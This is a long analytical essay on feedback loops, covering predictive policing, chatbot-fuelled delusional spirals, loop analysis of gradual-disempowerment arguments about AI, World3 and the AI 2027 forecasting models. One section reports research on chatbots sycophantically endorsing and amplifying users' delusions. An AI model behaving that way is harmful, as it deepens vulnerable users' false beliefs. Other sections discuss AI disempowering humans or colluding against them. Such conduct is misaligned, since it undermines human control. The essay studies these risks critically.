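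Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to the red district and 11% of visits to the black one. The black district should get 52% of the patrols, but its share eventually approaches 100%. When the urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, it gains 11 black balls for every 10 red ones. The officer then visits the black district more often, which increases its advantage. Once 60% of the balls are black, the urn gains 16.5 black balls for every 10 red ones. If both districts have the same crime rate, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early days.

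The loop can take a very long time to run away. Starting from ten balls of each colour, the average path takes about 37 years of daily patrols to reach 60% black and billions of years to reach 90%. The loop runs away faster if crime rates differ more or old records expire, because each new record then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with about 3.7 and 2.8 drug incidents a day, and removed 1% of the balls each day. Within 1,000 days, the first district was getting all the patrols instead of the correct 57%.

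Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If these reports are accurate and make up half the weight of the data, the runaway shrinks to a small error. The formula in the paper then gives the black district 53.6% of patrols instead of 52.4%, and the busier Oakland district 60% instead of 57%. Real reports are probably less accurate, and in simulations of PredPol, a widely used policing program, feedback distorted patrols even with many reports.

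A simple correction removes the feedback from discovered crimes. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two balls differ in colour. If 90% of the balls are red, this discards 90% of the crimes discovered in the red district and 10% of those discovered in the black one, which exactly offsets the difference in visits. New balls are then added in proportion to the true crime rates. In the simulations, the correction brought the urn to the split that matches those rates, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around it.

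The field data add less than they seem to, because the loop runs only in a computer simulation. Oakland's police records supply the starting balls, and health surveys supply the estimates of drug use. Police could test the loop in a city by sending a small random share of patrols without using the software and checking whether its predictions drift away from what those patrols find.

"Models learn from the output of earlier models" can describe a design in which error grows without limit, one in which it levels off, or one in which it disappears. "Police find crime where they look" fits both a district that gets every patrol and one that gets slightly too many. These cases differ in how much of each round's data the loop has just produced. The easiest experiment to build sets that share to 100%, which is usually the least realistic choice, so a good experiment should try several values.

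### Chatbots that reinforce delusions

For someone who spends most of the day talking to a chatbot, that share may really be close to 100%. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a user voices a false belief, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more convinced and says so. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a support group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of such spirals. The paper also uses a formal model to argue that even a perfectly rational user can spiral if the chatbot is too agreeable.

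Most of the studies test only part of this loop. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes experiments in which agreeable replies increased people's trust in a chatbot and their dependence on it, which is evidence for one link. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tests chatbots over 12 turns, but its simulated user moves through four phases at fixed points, so the chatbot's replies can't change how far the user's delusion goes. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests chatbots on more realistic inputs, 677 histories from real conversations, but the users can't react to the new responses. Dohnány and colleagues did let both sides react, though a language model played the user. In more than 300 conversations of ten turns, they found that paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

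*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated rounds with real people, using 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The researchers used an AI to label each message that endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much each message changed the odds that later ones would endorse one. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the data significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user.

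The strongest influence on the chatbot was its own earlier messages, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The chatbot's influence on the user was smaller, raising the user's odds of endorsing one by about half. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but it faded within a turn or two. The verbal argument, in which the chatbot mainly echoes the user, therefore leaves out the chatbot's effect on itself, which may be the most important part of the loop.

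This is the most realistic of the chatbot studies, but it has no control group. Something else, such as a user's worsening illness, could make both sides' messages more delusional without either influencing the other. The participants were people who felt chatbots had harmed them. Human raters judged that about a third of the user messages the AI labelled as delusional were not.

Inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical, as Mehta and colleagues note. But researchers could test the chatbot's influence on itself without putting anyone at risk. They could replay real conversations to a chatbot, remove its earlier delusional messages from half of them, and compare what it writes next. If it endorses the delusion much less often in the edited half, companies could weaken the loop by keeping such messages out of the text the chatbot reads before it replies.

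## Combining many loops when only their directions are known

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on a whole economy, culture and government, but some prominent arguments about AI involve feedback loops that connect all three. These arguments include the direction of each influence but not its strength.

Ecologists have a similar problem. They often know which species eats which, but measuring how strongly each affects the others takes years of fieldwork. In the 1970s the ecologist Richard Levins developed *loop analysis* to work out what follows from the directions alone. Justus (2006) notes in *Loop analysis and qualitative modeling* that economists have long used the same mathematics under other names.

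### Counting the routes

Loop analysis is used to work out whether one variable ends up higher or lower when something permanently pushes another up. Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, use the example of a plankton community with five variables: phytoplankton (tiny drifting plants), the zooplankton that eat them, bacteria, the protozoa that eat the bacteria, and dissolved nutrients.

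Suppose phytoplankton get a lasting boost. It can reach the bacteria by three routes:

- Phytoplankton release carbon compounds that bacteria feed on, so bacteria increase.
- Phytoplankton use up nutrients that bacteria need, so bacteria decrease.
- Phytoplankton feed zooplankton, which return nutrients to the water, so bacteria increase.

Two routes point up and one points down, so the method predicts more bacteria. The *weight* of the prediction is the net number of routes divided by the total:

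weight = |2 − 1| / (2 + 1) = 1/3

Strictly, the method counts cycles, each of which combines a route with the feedback among the variables outside the route. In this example, those variables only limit their own growth, so each route makes one cycle. Loops among those variables would add more terms.

If all the routes point the same way, the weight is 1 and the direction is certain, however strong or weak each link is. If equal numbers point each way, the weight is 0. A weight of 0.5 means that three routes point one way for every one that points the other way.

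A majority can be wrong because one strong route may outweigh two weak ones. The plankton model makes 25 predictions, one for how each variable responds to a push on each variable. When Dambacher and colleagues put in plausible strengths, the eight predictions with weights below 0.5 were all wrong, and the other 17 were right. Five of the eight were ties, for which the method predicts no change. Another of the eight was the prediction about bacteria, where competition for nutrients outweighed the other two routes combined.

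### How reliable the count is

Dambacher and colleagues then tested the method on 18 webs of five or ten variables. They kept the direction of every arrow and drew the strengths at random, with the strongest up to 100 times as strong as the weakest. Each web got 5,000 draws in each of two scenarios, which differed in how strongly the variables limited themselves. The predicted direction was generally right more than 90% of the time when the weight was above 0.5, but reliability fell quickly below that. The count predicted the size of a response poorly.

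This test compares the method with simulations rather than nature. Every simulated web had exactly the arrows in its diagram, so the test could not reveal errors caused by missing arrows. The researchers also discarded all sets of strengths that kept the web from settling, which are the cases that matter most in an argument about runaway.

The field evidence is thin. Dambacher and colleagues cite a study from 2000 that used loop analysis to reject simple food-chain models of how ecosystems respond to added nutrients. They had also used the method to explain published results on snowshoe hares, which is easier than predicting results in advance. For two well-studied food webs, the method gives almost no usable predictions. In Narragansett Bay, the predictions had an average weight of 0.10, and none reached 0.31. In an abandoned field, only 4 of 36 predictions had a weight above zero, and all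 four had a weight of 0.10.

Larger webs are harder to predict because they contain more routes, whose effects tend to point in different directions. In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) found that with only about 25 interactions, the outcome is already too uncertain to predict unless ecologists know the strengths of the interactions well. But even poor estimates of the strengths gave more certainty on average than the directions alone, so guesses about which links are strong and which are weak are still worth writing down.

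Rough estimates of interaction strengths are more useful for judging whether a web settles at all. According to *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* (2015), estimates right only to the nearest power of ten can predict this with good accuracy, although small errors can badly distort predictions about a single species.

### Why directions cannot establish runaway

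Loop analysis assumes that the system starts in balance and settles into a new one after it is disturbed. Justus points out that, strictly, it covers only tiny changes, so it gives little information about how most real systems respond to large shocks. These assumptions don't hold for a system that runs away.

In a few webs, the directions alone guarantee that the system settles after a small disturbance. Justus gives a set of conditions from 1965: every variable limits itself, no two variables reinforce each other, and no loop passes through three or more variables. Most AI risk arguments describe webs that fail these conditions because their variables reinforce each other. Whether such a web settles or runs away depends on the strengths of the effects.

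In *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, Giordano and Altafini study webs in which every loop is reinforcing, apart from each variable's limit on itself. If such a web settles, every response has a fixed direction, however strong or weak the links are. A single balancing loop between two or more variables removes this guarantee. An author who leaves out all the balancing loops will therefore always get a clear direction, so that direction is not evidence that the story is complete.

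### Gradual disempowerment as a web

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state have served people partly because they relied on people to work, create and govern. As AI takes over these roles, that reliance ends, and voting and consumer choice lose some of their influence. The three systems also affect one another. Economic power shapes culture and politics, cultural change alters economic and political behaviour, and governments regulate both the economy and culture.

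A small version of this web needs three variables:

- **AI's share of the economy**, as a percentage of output.
- **Harmful culture**, the hours people spend on AI-made content that leaves them worse off.
- **Government neglect**, the percentage of popular policies that the government fails to carry out.

Each variable increases the other two. These six arrows form five reinforcing loops, three between pairs and two through all three variables. Suppose that each variable also limits itself, and that each arrow passes on a fraction s of any change, measured in comparable units. Each loop between a pair then has a gain of s², and each longer loop has a gain of s³. The web settles if

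3s² + 2s³ < 1

which is true when s is below 0.5. At 0.4, each pair has a gain of only 0.16, but a lasting push on all three variables grows to five times its original size. At 0.6, any pair would settle without the third variable, but the three together run away. This supports the central claim that Kulveit and colleagues make about mutual reinforcement, because someone who studied each pair separately would miss the danger. A rough estimate of s would be enough if it were near 0.1 or 1, but not if it were near 0.5.

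### Adding the opposing routes

Jedlička finds that this argument leaves out organised opposition, which has precedents. The Luddites smashed machines in 1811–1812, though with little lasting effect, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand protection from AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* gives money as another opposing influence. Even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the companies and machines, and governments can tax any income that AIs earn and give the revenue to citizens. People can then use this money to influence politics and pay for culture that is good for them.

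The table shows how adding links affects the prediction that a larger AI share of the economy increases government neglect. Each row keeps the links from the rows above it.

| Links added | Routes that increase neglect | Routes that reduce neglect | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three original variables | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Job losses cause protest, and protest reduces neglect | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Harmful culture weakens protest | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
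| Income from AI gives citizens political influence | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| The same income reduces harmful culture | 3 | 4 | 0.14, towards less neglect |
| The same income makes people protest less | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Each added link is plausible, but adding them changes the prediction from certain to reversed to tied. The directions alone therefore don't support a forecast that governments will neglect their citizens more, or that they will neglect them less. Jedlička's own account includes groups that depend on AI for their living and defend it politically, which would add another route towards neglect.

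Arrows that lead into the economy or out of government are not part of this count. For example, the count is the same whether or not the government uses AI to suppress protest. These arrows close the loops, so they affect how large the change becomes and whether the web settles, but not the direction of this response if it does settle.

One policy conclusion still holds, which is that a lasting boost to protest, such as stronger legal protection for strikes, reduces neglect in every row that includes protest. This requires only that the whole web settles and that the loops among the economy, culture and citizens' income have a total gain below 1. Protest affects only government in this web, so no second route can cancel its effect.

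Even this depends on the direction of one disputed arrow. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance. If that is right, protest makes government worse, and the arrow should have a plus sign. Real governments respond in both ways, and loop analysis can't show which response is more common.

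Rough estimates of each link's strength help more than further counting. In the fifth row, suppose every link passes on half of a change. The routes that increase neglect then add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or 0.875, and those that reduce it add up to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 0.69. Neglect rises, even though more routes reduce it than increase it, because long routes lose more of the change than short ones. If citizens' income had twice as much influence on government, the routes that reduce neglect would add up to about 0.94, and neglect would fall.

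Much therefore depends on how much of AI's income reaches ordinary people. The essay on gradual disempowerment accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much capital by default, so it expects power to become concentrated in a small group rather than lost to humanity as a whole. For everyone outside that group, the route through income would be weak unless governments taxed AI heavily and shared the proceeds.

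When someone can give a range for each link's strength, Giordano and Altafini offer a stricter test. If the web settles throughout those ranges, checking every combination of the highest and lowest values is enough. If the response has the same direction in all of them, it has that direction everywhere in between. With ten uncertain links, this takes 1,024 calculations, which a computer can do almost instantly.

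### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" path to catastrophe. In the paper's scenario for 2040, AI has made propaganda more persuasive and cyberattacks more damaging, surveillance has spread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each harm leaves society less able to cope with the next, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

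Loop analysis can't test this argument, because a collapse is a large move away from balance. A simple stock model can at least show that the argument is coherent. Let D be the damage to society on a scale from 0 to 100, and h the new harm each year. Society repairs 10% of the damage a year when D is small, but repair slows as damage grows and stops at 100:

dD/dt = h − 0.1·D·(1 − D/100)

| New harm per year | Damage settles at | Runs away above | Sudden shock needed for collapse |
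|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 89 | 77 |
| 2 | 28 | 72 | 45 |
| 2.4 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | never settles | | none |

Between the second and third rows, yearly harm rises by only a fifth, but the largest shock society can withstand shrinks by more than half. This is the pattern Kasirzadeh describes, in which society looks stable while its margin of safety disappears. But the directions of influence are the same in all four rows, including the first, where society is very safe. Whether the world is nearer the first row or the fourth depends on the rates of harm and repair. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate these rates, leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work, and draws the path to collapse on a time axis without units.

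### Whether to warn before anyone can measure

The best argument for an early warning is that the loop may weaken the means of correcting it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to undermine things such as voting and consumer choice, and they expect the loss of human influence to be effectively irreversible. By the time researchers had measured every link, people might no longer be able to act on the results. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, adds that governments may lose the ability to notice the problem, because experts in long-term risks leave institutions that keep diverting them to the latest crisis.

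Sahoo also simulates the process and finds that it becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These dates are far more precise than the evidence allows, because the model describes governments that run on artificial general intelligence, and nobody has yet been able to measure how strong the links in such a government would be.

The essay on gradual disempowerment instead treats the slow pace as a reason to leave most of the work for later, because people will understand the problem much better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. Its author also questions how strong the pressure to compete is, since only a few countries and companies lead in AI and the people who run them have strong reasons not to lose control. He or she guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers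 intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

The same essay contains a good reply to its own argument. People who hand more decisions to AI may gain an advantage over those who don't, while the share that all people control together shrinks. Anyone who holds back loses influence. Waiting is safe only if people notice the problem and respond before they have lost much control, and the essay doesn't estimate how fast they would respond or how fast they would lose control. This seems a better argument for monitoring now than for putting off the work.

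Tyler Cowen rejects the warning more completely in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He doubts that humans were ever in control, expects AI to be widely owned, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is the likelier outcome. He wants to see a model of how likely AIs around the world are to collude against people. But all five reinforcing loops in the web above can arise without collusion, from governments and companies each responding to their own incentives. Competition between AIs with different owners could still be a balancing influence, and Cowen is right that Kulveit and colleagues have not shown that it would be too weak.

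A warning needs less evidence than a forecast. The case for gradual disempowerment is strong enough to justify measuring its links, but too weak to support a date or a claim that the process is inevitable. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* suggests monitoring how many people belong to the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. In the model's end state, one minimal group can settle every decision. RAND recommends "agency evaluations", which would test whether an AI system reduces the number of people in such groups or controls which options reach them.

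Researchers could also begin estimating some of the links before more advanced AI exists. Governments funded by oil already depend less on taxes from their citizens' work. Comparing them before and after large changes in the oil price would give a rough estimate of how much that independence increases neglect. These countries also differ in how widely they share the oil money and how freely people can protest, so comparing them could show how strongly each of these counteracts neglect.

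## Deciding how far to trust a loop model with numbers

A loop model with equations and numbers can produce a date or a quantity, which a diagram cannot. But if most of the numbers are guesses, the result may be little more than a guess. Specialists in system dynamics have argued since the 1980s about whether such a model is worth building.

### Simulating with guessed numbers

In *Qualitative Modelling in System Dynamics*, Coyle (1999) argued that guessed numbers can make a simulation more misleading than the diagram it came from. His main example is a 1977 model of the ninth-century collapse of the Maya civilisation. In the theory behind it, rulers who felt their prestige slipping made more commoners build monuments. This left fewer people to farm, so food ran short, and the rulers ordered still more monuments, perhaps to placate the gods.

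Coyle found the diagram of this loop useful because it showed that the theory could explain a collapse. But to simulate the loop, the modellers had to choose numbers, such as 1,000 years for the useful life of a monument and 75 years for the period over which rulers averaged their building record. Coyle saw "not a shred of evidence" for the 75 years. In the simulation, about three million Maya die within a decade of the year 800, and soon afterwards the population is far below one person. There is little evidence that ordinary Maya actually died out suddenly, and millions of their descendants live in Guatemala today.

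The way modellers combine their guesses also affects the result. Suppose poor quality, high prices and bad service would each halve a company's orders. Multiplying the three effects leaves 12.5% of normal orders, while counting only the worst one leaves 50%. Coyle had seen models that multiplied as many as ten such effects. If each of the ten halves orders, multiplying them leaves about 500 times fewer orders than counting only the worst one.

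Coyle's best case for using a diagram alone comes from hospital care for elderly people with mild psychiatric disorders, who go home after treatment and return when they get worse. A longer stay keeps them well for longer, up to a point, but beyond that it makes them dependent on the hospital and brings them back sooner. Nobody knew where that point was, but Coyle still used the diagram to find a possible improvement. Hospital staff saw only their own waiting list, not the patients family doctors expected to send soon, so he proposed a committee to review both every few months and adjust the length of treatment.

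Homer and Oliva (2001), in *Maps and models in system dynamics*, replied that simulation nearly always adds something, even when the numbers are very uncertain. People can test a simulation, but they can rarely infer behaviour reliably from a diagram. If the uncertainty is too great for a firm conclusion, the simulation can still show which missing information would allow one. Coyle accepts that nobody can reliably infer behaviour from a complex diagram.

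The Maya model arguably supports Homer and Oliva more than Coyle. The diagram seemed to explain the collapse, and only the simulation showed that, with these numbers, the theory implies that nobody survives. The modellers could then have varied the 75 years and the other guesses to see whether any plausible values left survivors. If none did, that would be evidence against the theory. The hospital example supports Coyle better, because the advice to look at both waiting lists doesn't depend on any of the missing numbers and takes little effort to act on. Homer and Oliva recommend simulation when the stakes are significant and there is enough time and money, which is true of many decisions about AI risk.

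Homer later proposed a compromise in the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*, based on the way medical researchers grade studies. Evidence for a model's structure comes from experts and from focused studies of cause and effect, while evidence for its behaviour comes from comparing its output with historical records. A model gets an A if it has strong evidence of both kinds and people can test it reliably. A model with only one kind gets a B at best, and a model with neither gets a C. A diagram has no output to test, so it can get at most a B, but a diagram whose links rest on good studies would outrank a simulation full of guesses.

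It is unclear how much numbers improve a loop model's forecasts of real events. A direct test would give models with and without numbers the same past events and compare their forecasts. Coyle called for research into what numbers add, but Homer, writing about the dispute some twenty years later, mentions no such test. Coyle does report that a leading consultancy generally got more insight from quantified models, but these were the consultants' insights, not their clients', and it is unclear what counted as an insight. The ecological tests of sign-only predictions don't settle the question either, because they used simulated food webs.

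### The fifty-year record of World3

World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, has one of the longest records of any quantified loop model. It simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 in five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, natural resources and pollution. In the standard run, resources run out by the middle of this century, and industry, food and population fall steeply. If the world starts with twice the resources, industry grows further, and pollution causes the collapse instead.

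The science writer Brian Hayes rebuilt the program line by line for his *American Scientist* article "Computation and the Human Predicament" (2012). He counted about 150 equations, of which only 12 describe stocks and 21 describe flows. The rest connect them, often through long chains. Spending on services, for example, affects the death rate through about a dozen steps, one of which uses a table of nine numbers. The model needs more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

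World3 also combines guesses in the way Coyle warned about, by multiplying the effects of health services, food, pollution and crowding on life expectancy. It then keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. If each of the four effects were 20% too high, their product would be about twice what it should be.

Critics have called World3 too complicated, because you don't need a computer to show that exponential growth can't last forever, and too simple, because it treats coal, iron and diamonds as one resource. The economist William Nordhaus titled his 1973 review of World2, Forrester's earlier version, *World Dynamics: Measurements without Data*. Hayes makes the related complaint that World3's developers tried to get its numbers right but never analysed how errors in them would affect the results.

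*The Limits to Growth* kept its main conclusions in new editions in 1992 and 2004. Its authors and Forrester said that the graphs showed only the system's "dynamic tendencies" and were not predictions. Hayes points out that the book nevertheless makes blunt statements about the future, and that Forrester advised Congress to curb investment in industry and food production. This criticism seems right, because advice with such serious consequences needs a model that accurately predicts what will happen if the advice is not followed.

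Comparisons with later data are a better defence. In 2008 Graham Turner compared the model with data for 1970–2000 and reported a close match. The best fit was the standard run, which ends in collapse. This was a real test because the scenarios came out before most of those years.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the comparison with more recent data and four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model. The article grew out of a master's thesis, Branderhorst (2020), *Update to Limits to Growth*, which Herrington wrote under an earlier surname. It compared ten variables, including population, food, pollution and industrial output, and ranked the scenarios as follows:

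| Scenario | Main assumption | What happens | Fit with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | historical averages continue | collapse from about 2030 as resources run short | third |
| Business as usual 2 | twice the resources | sharp decline caused by pollution | joint first |
| Comprehensive technology | very rapid technical progress | moderate decline | joint first |
| Stabilised world | new technology and different social priorities | no collapse | last |

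All four scenarios fitted the data closely, including one with no collapse. The thesis calls this fit "a testament to the accuracy of World3". But for several variables, the scenarios separate clearly only after 2020, and the data ended before then. When two scenarios predict the same data equally well, the data can't show which is right. The fit is evidence that World3 describes growth well, but it is little evidence about whether that growth will end in collapse.

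The scenarios separate so late because their differences hardly matter during growth. Doubling the world's resources changes little while resources are still plentiful, just as two cars with different amounts of fuel can drive equally fast until one runs out.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model's numbers to fit the data better. The largest relative changes were to how long industrial equipment lasts, how slowly pollution takes effect and how fast land becomes built up. The improved run still collapses, but most variables peak higher and a few years later. This shows that the collapse doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the old version.

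Nebel and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that the collapse will happen. They adjusted 35 numbers to match eight sets of data, so a good match with the same data is not a successful prediction. They also kept the model's equations, in which the stock of non-renewable resources can only shrink. If people can replace a scarce material with a common one, that assumption is wrong, and no choice of numbers will fix it. Their run comes closest to the original business-as-usual scenario, which Herrington had ranked third, so the two studies don't agree on which scenario the world has been following.

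### How *AI 2027* turned a loop into a date

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a world in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project supported it with forecasting models. The simpler one has three steps:

1. Project how long a coding task AI can complete with 80% reliability, starting from 15 minutes. In one version this time horizon doubles every 4.5 months. In another, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
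2. Choose the time horizon at which AI counts as a "superhuman coder", which does the work of the best engineers much faster and more cheaply. One forecaster chose 1.5 months and another chose 10 years.
3. Shorten the wait, because better AI speeds up the research that produces it.

The third step is the feedback loop. In one forecaster's central estimates, AI multiplies the speed of software research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The model averages this multiplier with 1, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI doesn't speed up. Suppose the remaining progress would take four years without the loop. Halfway through that progress, the multiplier is 3.1, so progress is about twice as fast as normal. With the loop, the four years shrink to about 2.1.

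In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a physicist who writes as titotal objected most strongly to the version in which doublings get shorter. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. That total doesn't depend on the starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035.

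The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling, because it expects doublings to get easier as AI gets more capable. That is a fair reply to the nanosecond example, but it also shows how much the result depends on the 10% figure, which the original model treated as exact. At 5%, the curve would take 90 months instead of 45 to reach infinity.

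titotal also ran the loop backwards. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The project traced much of the poor fit to a bug in how the multiplier rose between its starting and final values. The shape of that rise matters a great deal. Suppose that only the part of the multiplier above 1 grows exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. The multiplier is then 1.9 at the halfway point instead of 3.1, and the four-year wait shrinks to 2.6 years instead of 2.1. Both versions have the same loop, the same starting value and the same final value.

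We can't tell from past data which curve is right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 measurements of time horizons. Both matched the data about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. The AI Futures Project agreed with this point.

Fixing the bug would have moved the median date back by about nine months. All the corrections together moved one forecaster's median from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. It still defends publishing such models, because people must make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and it considers intuition plus a model better than intuition alone. titotal prefers plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The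 project wants such plans too, but argues that they must include preparing for AI to arrive soon.

### The successor and a simpler rival

The project replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which accounts for diminishing returns. It first estimates when AI will automate coding, and then how quickly AI will learn to choose good experiments. The new model is more realistic but requires 33 parameters. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only the parameter that controls whether doublings get easier can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

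Thomas Kwa, who wrote that note, built a version with eight parameters. It uses the equation for software progress from the discussion of r, with research effort split into people and computing power:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S (software quality) and β (diminishing returns) are the same as before. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and computing power speed up research. As f rises, people concentrate on the tasks that remain. If AI does 99% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. But with α at about 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, this makes research only 2.5 times as fast (100^0.2). Much of the remaining speedup comes from growth in computing power.

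Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. This result is fairly stable, since even a high β of 0.9 delays it only to 2034. However, Kwa describes the assumptions behind the parameters as "basically educated guesses" and sees no feasible way to test the model on earlier years, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. World3 could at least be compared with decades of population and industrial growth. The loop in which AI speeds up AI research has less than two years of history, so a model of it could hardly get more than a B by Homer's standard.

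### How the AI forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* contains many checkable predictions. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 had gone about 65% as fast as the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. An outside project, described in *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, also grades the predictions, but it calibrates itself partly against the authors' own grades.

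The scenario predicted OpenAI's annualised revenue well, giving $18 billion when the real figure was about $20 billion. It also predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. Neither result is much evidence about the loop, because revenue and test scores can rise without AI speeding up research. The research speed-up, which drives the loop, was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025.

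*AI 2027* predicted revenue better than forecasters without a loop model did, but it was no better on coding. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025, when the real score was 81%. They also underestimated the revenue of leading AI companies by about half. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of *AI 2027*'s specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

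Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that time horizons were growing almost exactly as fast as in a typical run of their model that matched the scenario's pace. That sounds like support for the loop, but a simple trend does well too. METR's 50% time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026. Starting from one hour, the simple curves would have given:

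| Growth over 20 months, without the research loop | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months, METR's original long-run trend | 7 hours |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | 22 hours |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 48 hours |

The seven-month trend was clearly too slow. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months comes closest, but METR has changed its tasks since 2025, so the gap between 22 and 48 hours is too small to rule out the accelerating curve.

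The next surprise, in the other direction, was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This implied that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that this put the real speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive of their own forecasts, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

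The miss is a reason to think the model's range was too narrow, although events with a 4% chance sometimes happen and the estimate of 1.7 is uncertain. METR writes that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027. After METR's report, all of the project's forecasters expected that an AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. One of their methods keeps only the model runs that match METR's new estimate of 1.7, and its median is February 2027. Updating on new evidence is reasonable, but the forecasters selected these runs to match the estimate, so the match doesn't count as a success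 for the model. A better test will be to compare its forecasts with what happens in 2027.

### Checks before relying on a model

The most basic check is to vary all the uncertain numbers together, over ranges that reflect how little anyone knows about them. Changing one at a time misses harmful combinations. With eight parameters, trying every combination of high and low values takes 256 runs, but with 33 it takes more than eight billion, so modellers usually draw values at random. Any uncertain number they hold fixed, such as the 10% in the first *AI 2027* model, makes the forecast look more certain than it is. The runs also show which numbers affect the forecast most, and those are the ones to measure next.

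Changing the numbers doesn't test the equations, so modellers should also replace any equation they chose mainly for convenience. They could let the worst effect dominate instead of multiplying all the effects, or let AI's contribution to research rise along a different curve. In the example with the four-year wait, changing the curve alone added half a year. If the conclusion appears with only one form of the equation, the evidence has to support that form.

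A model should also predict data that its authors did not use to build it. They can fit the model to the years before some date and test it on the later years, which should be ones for which rival models' predictions differ. For World3, that means the years since 2020, with all four scenarios left unchanged. For the AI models, the authors could save their November 2026 forecasts, including the predicted speed-up of research for each quarter, and compare them with METR's later estimates.

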